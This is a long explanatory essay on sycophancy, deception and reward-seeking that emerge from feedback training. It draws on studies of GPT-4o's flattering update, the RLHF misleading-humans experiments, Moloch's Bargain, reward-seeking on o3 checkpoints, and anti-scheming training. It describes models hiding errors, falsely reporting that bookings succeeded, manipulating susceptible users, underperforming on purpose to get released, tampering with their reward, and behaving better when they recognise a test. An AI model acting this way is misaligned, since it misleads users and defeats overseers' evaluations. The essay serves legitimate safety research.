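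If sycophancy can spread through neutral comparisons, asking raters to stop rewarding flattery may not be enough to prevent it. To test whether the raters or the answers are the source, researchers could have two groups compare the same answers, then train a copy of one model on each group's comparisons. The first group would have written the prompts, and the second would be strangers who see the correct facts before rating. If only the first group's model became more sycophantic, the raters would be responsible. If both did, the answers themselves would be the more likely source.

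### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT

ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed short-term feedback only in general terms. Its second account, published on 2 May, listed the reward signal among several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data.

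Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

An invented example shows how much a change in weights could matter. Suppose correction scores one point higher than agreement on the main signal and one point lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, correction leads by 0.6 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 40%, agreement leads by 0.2. With β at 3 and a starting share of 20%, agreement would fall to 4% in the first case and rise to 31% in the second, even though neither signal had changed. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

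OpenAI's standard prelaunch evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

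By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. The next day it began to withdraw the model completely, which took about 24 hours. The company has said that the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and base more of its feedback on users' long-term satisfaction.

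OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the model supports the optimists' claim that developers can catch faults between releases. But this fault was easy to notice, and the model had already passed a test based on users' approval. A model that agreed with people more subtly might have stayed in use much longer. OpenAI's first response was to restore an older model, so the episode doesn't show that another round of feedback would have fixed the new one.

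### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

More than a year later, leading models still often gave in to users who were wrong. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each objection to the previous answer. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false claim as a general truth. On 100 questions with a false premise, the results were:

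| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2–8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have affected its own score, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts sampled. Few people would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

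Some models write out their reasoning before answering, so Tang and colleagues could check whether these models had lost track of the facts. In 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, the correct position was still present in the reasoning. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described this claim as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the answer left out the correction. If the written reasoning reflects what a model internally represents as true, many of these failures are dishonest as well as untruthful.

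*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter conversations, with five messages from a simulated user, on topics such as work, health and relationships. It tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Grok 4.6 failed least often, at 26.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on 42.3%, GLM 5.3 on 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 64.4%. About a third of failures were severe, and 94% of those the judge cited came after the model's first reply. The rates overstate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed.

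A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy sharply reduced failures, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made the models colder. Gemini failed to respond properly to users' feelings 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. Another prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, cut Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% and Gemini's to 24.9% without making either model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that current models can correct people far more often than they do by default. Pulipaka and colleagues add that nobody has yet established a reliable way to fix sycophancy in training.

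There is no good evidence that sycophancy has fallen across the industry. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 adversarial prompts to eight Gemini models from three generations and scored their sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the generation between them did markedly worse. Anthropic's own audits show a small improvement between two recent models. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That audit measures unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, so a model could improve on it and still give in when a user keeps pushing.

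## What happens when raters cannot tell a false answer from a true one

Raters who want true answers can still reward false ones, because they may lack the time, knowledge or access needed to check them. Optimists expect these mistakes to be scattered, so that true answers still get higher ratings on average and training raises both approval and accuracy. Sceptics expect approval to rise faster than accuracy, and the remaining errors to become harder to spot. Researchers can test these predictions by measuring how often raters approve false answers before and after training.

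### A rater who sees only the log

An AI agent that installs software may run dozens of commands, while the person judging it reads only a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches in such cases. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each run looks to the rater, and training favours the policy whose runs look best.

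Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy is worse than the best one, but the rater underestimates it by less, because it spends effort making its good work visible. They prove that the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same log, the favoured policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not one that RLHF favours.

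One of their examples uses invented numbers to show how this happens. An agent tries to install a package, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points. A failure that the agent reports is worth −4, and a failure whose error message it hides is worth −5, because the user carries on unaware. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. The rater therefore values an empty log at −1 (20% of −5).

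| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training favours hiding errors, and would do so for any rater who put the chance of a hidden failure below 80%.

Training can also go wrong when raters are suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, just as a skipped one does, but the agent can print a long report that proves success and slightly annoys the user. A success is worth 6 without the report and 5 with it. If the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a success or a skipped installation, which is worth 0, a success without the report looks worth 3, so training favours the long report. A more trusting rater would stop rewarding long reports, but might then reward an agent for skipping the installation.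 In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that trained agents switched between these behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

Repeated rounds of feedback could correct the first failure if someone discovered it. Raters who learned that the agent hides errors would distrust empty logs, so hiding errors would no longer earn better ratings. But if raters only compare more logs of the same kind, they will keep making the same mistake.

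Developers could also try to correct for the rater's limited view. If they know what the rater believes on seeing each log, they can sometimes infer the true values from the rater's choices. In four toy cases, this method found the best policy three times where ordinary RLHF had not, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. However, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was ready to hide an error, so no number of comparisons can show how the rater would value the two cases separately.

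### Three minutes to check an answer

The theory leaves open how often real people are misled, and by how much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote Python programs for difficult problems, each with about 34 unit tests.

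For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of a rater, since people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the two-test reward agreed with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another.

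After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged the models' work. They did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so few readers could have finished one in three minutes.

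| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance, so a second round of feedback from them would have started with verdicts that were wrong more often than right.

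After training, the reading model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and it no longer weakened its own case partway through an argument. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

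The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, instead of an imitation of a rater's judgment. Accuracy then rose, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the misleading answers, since reinforcement learning with an accurate reward mostly avoided them.

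They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model, possibly because that model did not represent its programs as wrong. If so, the programs were untruthful but not dishonest.

### A replication with the opposite result

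Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut each passage to under 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received no passage at all. When the researchers reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

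Without the full story, the policy usually could not know the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward only persuasive arguments. Chandna and colleagues fixed this in the set-up that used the ChatbotArena reward model by giving both models the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the story.

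Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were intentional, since real raters often lack time to read a long source. That is true of many raters, but in ordinary use the policy has usually received the whole document. Neither experiment tested the most informative case, in which the policy has the whole document but the rater has not read all of it.

The replication has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their work undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, but not the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The programming result is less vulnerable, because the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. But a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused raters. The programming study also had only ten raters, and the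 rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Lies that only some users reward

Carroll also worked on an earlier experiment that supported the sceptics. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters over repeated rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers retrained it on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings these users gave.

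One task closely matches the theory of Lang and colleagues. The user asked for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Unlike the reading model, this model therefore had access to the relevant fact. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, discourage the user from travelling, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

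In another task, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. This is closer to sycophancy, because the user can see what the answer recommends. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers and the rest rewarded good advice, the model learned to encourage the 2% and treat everyone else properly. It told them apart by hints in their background descriptions. The hints originally suggested that the user was gullible, but the pattern also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

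The argument that training makes exploits common enough for raters to notice is weaker when a model misleads only susceptible users. Even if it misled all of them, only about 2% of conversations would be harmful, and someone who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of finding no harmful ones. The users who saw the harmful answers approved of them, so further rounds of their feedback would reinforce the behavior.

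The first of two remedies that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix public safety data, in which people had compared safe and harmful answers, into every round of training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests often failed to detect a problem anyway. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

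The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, though none was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. On therapy and political topics, the filter could recognise most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them by training on borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

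Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The training had not included written reasoning, so these justifications were a side effect. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, which makes it hard to say whether the model intended to manipulate anybody.

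### Winning over an audience

Businesses and campaigners may train models to write whatever sells or wins votes, and their audiences usually have little chance to check the claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social-media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies or news articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who chose between the messages.

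The researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked new messages against their sources and flagged false or harmful messages.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

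These figures need some care. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the "6.3%" model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. The next table keeps each run's results together and shows how common false claims were:

| Setting | Model | Trained on | Contests won | Messages with false claims, before and after |
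|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Winning messages | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Winning messages and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winning messages | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | Winning messages and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winning messages and comments | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Winning messages and comments | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

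The sales result is very weak evidence. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. Qwen's social-media posts are much better evidence, because the rate of false claims nearly tripled after training and hardly varied between checks. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. But Llama's posts became more accurate as they won more contests, so winning over an audience does not always require more falsehoods.

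The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims still increased by an average of 18%, and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell by about 6%.

Each model went through a single pass of training, so the experiment cannot show whether falsehoods would keep spreading over repeated rounds.

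### Simulated users, hurried raters and small models

Simulated users probably make deception look more successful than it would be with real people. A real traveller with no ticket would find out at the airport at the latest and could complain, but the conversation in the booking task ended before that point. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge to penalise invented claims. Still, simulated users' preferences can resemble those of real people. When people chose between Llama's product descriptions from before and after training, they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its success rate with the simulated audience.

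In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to give harmful answers even when only 2% of users were easy to exploit. This result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users. Paid raters are safer in this respect because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

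Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an argument about a long passage. They point out that developers also use ratings from anonymous visitors, who may spend only about a minute on each comparison. Raters with more time would surely catch more errors, so the results apply more to quick feedback collected at scale than to experts who have a day to check one answer.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and none of the experiments trained a larger model. A more capable model can produce the right answer more often, which makes it easier to earn approval with correct answers, but it can also write more convincing errors. The replication's improvement to 72% fits the first possibility, but that policy's reward model had access to the story.

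A better experiment would give a current model the whole passage and vary what the raters can see, from the answer alone to the full source with no time limit. Researchers would retrain the model for several rounds on new verdicts from the same raters, and measure accuracy and false approvals after each round. If accuracy kept rising even with hurried raters, the optimists would be right that imperfect checking is good enough. If false approvals rose whenever raters could not see the source, the sceptics would have the evidence they did not get from the original experiment.

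### When judging is easier than producing

Leike's argument that checking work is easier than producing it assumes that the difficulty of checking depends on the task. In the study by Wen and colleagues, it also depended on how the model had been trained. Given ten minutes per program, the same people misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF and 46% of those it wrote afterwards. A rater may find ordinary work easy to judge but have much more trouble with work that training has selected for passing that rater's checks.

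This problem does not arise when the check is complete, as it can be for a timetable or a formal proof. But many wrong programs can pass three simple tests, and training can find those programs as readily as correct ones. Accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every available test. In the replication, accuracy also improved a great deal once both the policy and the reward model could read the story.

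The premise is therefore a reasonable basis for repeated training where raters are likely to catch a false answer, even after training has favored answers that get past them. Giving raters more time or help from another model may make this true of more tasks. But a user who asked for a flight and could not see the booking tool's error message had no way to check the answer, however carefully they read it.

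## Whether penalties remove a behaviour or teach the model when to show it

When developers penalise a behaviour and it disappears from their tests, the model may have dropped it altogether or learned to show it only where it predicts no penalty. Optimists expect honesty learned in training to hold in most other situations, regardless of who is checking. Sceptics expect the model's honesty to depend on what it predicts its grader will reward, and to depend on this more as training continues.

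### Why further rounds may not separate the two

Suppose training shifts the odds between two whole strategies, as it did between answers in the earlier examples. A model can do what its developers want, or it can be reward-seeking, which means working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The odds start at nine to one in favour of doing what the developers want. Each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by exp(d), where d is the extra reward it earns on average. Where the grader is right, both strategies lead to the same answer, so d is zero and the odds are still nine to one after a thousand rounds.

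Now suppose the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and misjudges 2% of tasks. A model that predicts the grader perfectly earns 0.02 more on average, and the two strategies become equally likely after 110 rounds. If the developers then correct all the grader's mistakes, the strategies earn the same reward again, so the odds stop shifting but don't go back to nine to one.

Training would favour doing what the developers want over seeking reward only on tasks where a reward-seeking model wrongly predicts what its grader will reward. Even on those tasks, gradient descent could improve the model's predictions without stopping it from seeking reward.

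Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, make a similar argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The usual remedy for a wrong lesson is to add training tasks where the right and wrong lessons lead to different answers, but this may fail for the same reason.

They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour. The definition covers a model that wants approval, whether for its own sake or for another purpose such as avoiding modification. It excludes a model that earns high reward without representing the grader at all, the possibility Turner stresses.

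In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but left a stray block of data in the prompt that described a grader rewarding even ones. The model answered 4.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Describing a grader in the prompt can also mislead, because the model may suspect a test. When researchers described a grader whose preferences conflicted with the users', GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that the users preferred.

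Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company style guides. They made two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature, f, while another party wants the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the two parties trade preferences. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, which described what each party wanted but never how AI models responded, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. The measure is

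grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

The gap is 100 percentage points if the model always sides with the grader and zero if it gives both parties equal weight.

The researchers included the other party because documents about a single party had given misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. If the documents described only a grader, a model that simply aimed to help users might likewise infer that users share the grader's tastes.

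Most of the measurements used coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or a *comprehension*, a shorter form that does the same job. To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers put this down partly to weak training and partly to the original model's lean towards the grader.

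They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something broader than those tricks.

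### Promises at two stages of o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that built up o3's abilities. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both ways of assigning preferences to each pair. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader's preferences grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other party was users, leadership or an invented European law. Its preference for one party over the other changed comparatively little in pairs without the grader. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less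 certain on two of the other sets.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its work, so it has to break the promise or leave the task undone. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read the reverse. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise:

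| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing. At the late checkpoint, they rose by a factor of about 68. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

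Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Telling it that the grader rewarded finishing therefore made little difference, while telling it that the grader rewarded honesty made a very large one. This gives some reason for optimism, since a company that rewarded honesty, and convinced the model that it did, would get an honest answer nine times in ten. But OpenAI's leadership also wanted honesty in the first set of documents, and that did little to restrain the late checkpoint.

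### How much the measurement can show

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The released o3 went through safety training that these checkpoints had not, so the figures don't describe its behaviour. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking, or only that it hadn't learned what the documents said.

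The extra training may change the model in ways unrelated to graders. More capable models might also detect that someone has altered their beliefs. Accidental differences between the documents could make one party seem more persuasive, but the researchers used the same documents at every checkpoint, so those differences can't easily explain why the gap grew. They also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

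One outside reader objected that the study measured only behaviour and didn't look for a representation of the grader inside the model. The reader also found it odd to set the grader against a company leadership with a strict policy on quotation marks, and thought that good safety training might teach a model to give its developers' wishes more weight. The objection about quotation marks doesn't apply to the honesty test, where the leadership wanted something a real company plausibly wants. Safety training may well help, but its usual form is unlikely to be enough, because the original gpt-oss-120b had already been through OpenAI's full post-training and still favoured the grader by 33 points on the loop test.

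According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. Some of these signs appeared when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Reward-seeking requires awareness of a grader, but that awareness is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behaviour would be.

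### Training against deception, and recognising the test

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train deception out of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the main results. The team measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught the models a short set of principles, starting with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. The team hoped the models would avoid deception because of the principles, not just because they expected a penalty.

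Different researchers built the tests, using different methods, so that they wouldn't resemble the training. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this figure directly with the others because it comes from a different method, but covert actions fell about thirtyfold while deception in these conversations fell only about twofold.

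One possible reason is that the models behaved better when they recognised a test. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning partway through a task. Removing remarks about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

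A rough calculation suggests that test awareness does not explain the whole drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so as often as it did before the training. It would then have to recognise at least 97% of the tests to produce that drop. Unless the model recognised that many, often without writing that it had, the training must also have changed how it behaved when it was unaware. Rare but serious failures remained after the training.

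Awareness of being tested can also grow without any training against deception. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues later used. The part of training that built up the model's abilities included no alignment tests. Yet over that period, when the model was given such tests, the share in which it wrote that it was probably facing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of a task's scenario, which they call *metagaming*, also increased on ordinary tests of engineering ability.

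They then compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. The results differed greatly from one test to another:

- When o3 had to falsify logs to avoid a penalty, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%.
- When it had to complete an impossible coding task or admit that it couldn't, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
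- When a high score on a test would stop the model from being released, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

The log test is the strongest evidence for optimists, because the bad behaviour and the reasoning about graders disappeared together. But in the same test, the late checkpoint's honesty had depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A model would get the same result if it had learned that graders reward honest logs and had stopped writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether this happened or the training removed the bad behaviour.

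Penalising a model's visible reasoning about cheating is risky because it can hide the cheating instead of stopping it. Baker and colleagues (2025) showed this in work cited by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

### When learned cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread beyond training, and researchers have used this to test how thoroughly later training repairs a model. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious deception. Some models went on to tamper with their own reward, which no task had trained them to do. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) report very similar results from a version of the experiment closer to ordinary feedback training.

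When McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, the original method never led to reward tampering. They then let the model see its score and reflect on what had gone wrong before trying again, and trained it on the successful attempts. Tampering appeared in two of three runs, though very rarely. Even without training, reflection changed what the model did. GPT-4o mini never falsified a particular checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2% of cases when it could reflect and retry. It is therefore less reassuring that training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, because a model that reflects on its failures will try things it otherwise wouldn't.

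In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about ways to cheat, either in a prompt or in training documents, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

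The researchers then tried to repair the models with ordinary feedback training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed the misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

This could have happened without the model concealing anything. The repair training used chats, and its effects may not have carried over to a different kind of task. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied feedback training worked better, as optimists would expect. Developers should therefore make the repair cover every setting in which the model will work, which is hard if nobody knows what the model has learned or where.

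### How widely does cheating spread?

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the wider misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most of the settings tried, even though the prompt told them not to. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One small model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of runs of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions.

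They also found that the training documents increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. The Anthropic team had seen no such effect. If the documents can do this, part of the spread might come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

Two further results suggest that the spread is limited. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o model trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on its main test of broader misalignment, though its researchers suspected subtler effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the Anthropic tests on o3's checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour either, but those checkpoints had rarely cheated successfully during training.

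A model can therefore become very sensitive to what its grader rewards without becoming malicious in general. That makes the worst outcomes less likely but does little for truthfulness, because even a model without malice can give a false answer that its grader prefers.

### Repairs that depend on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested repair training more directly. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to make models give harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

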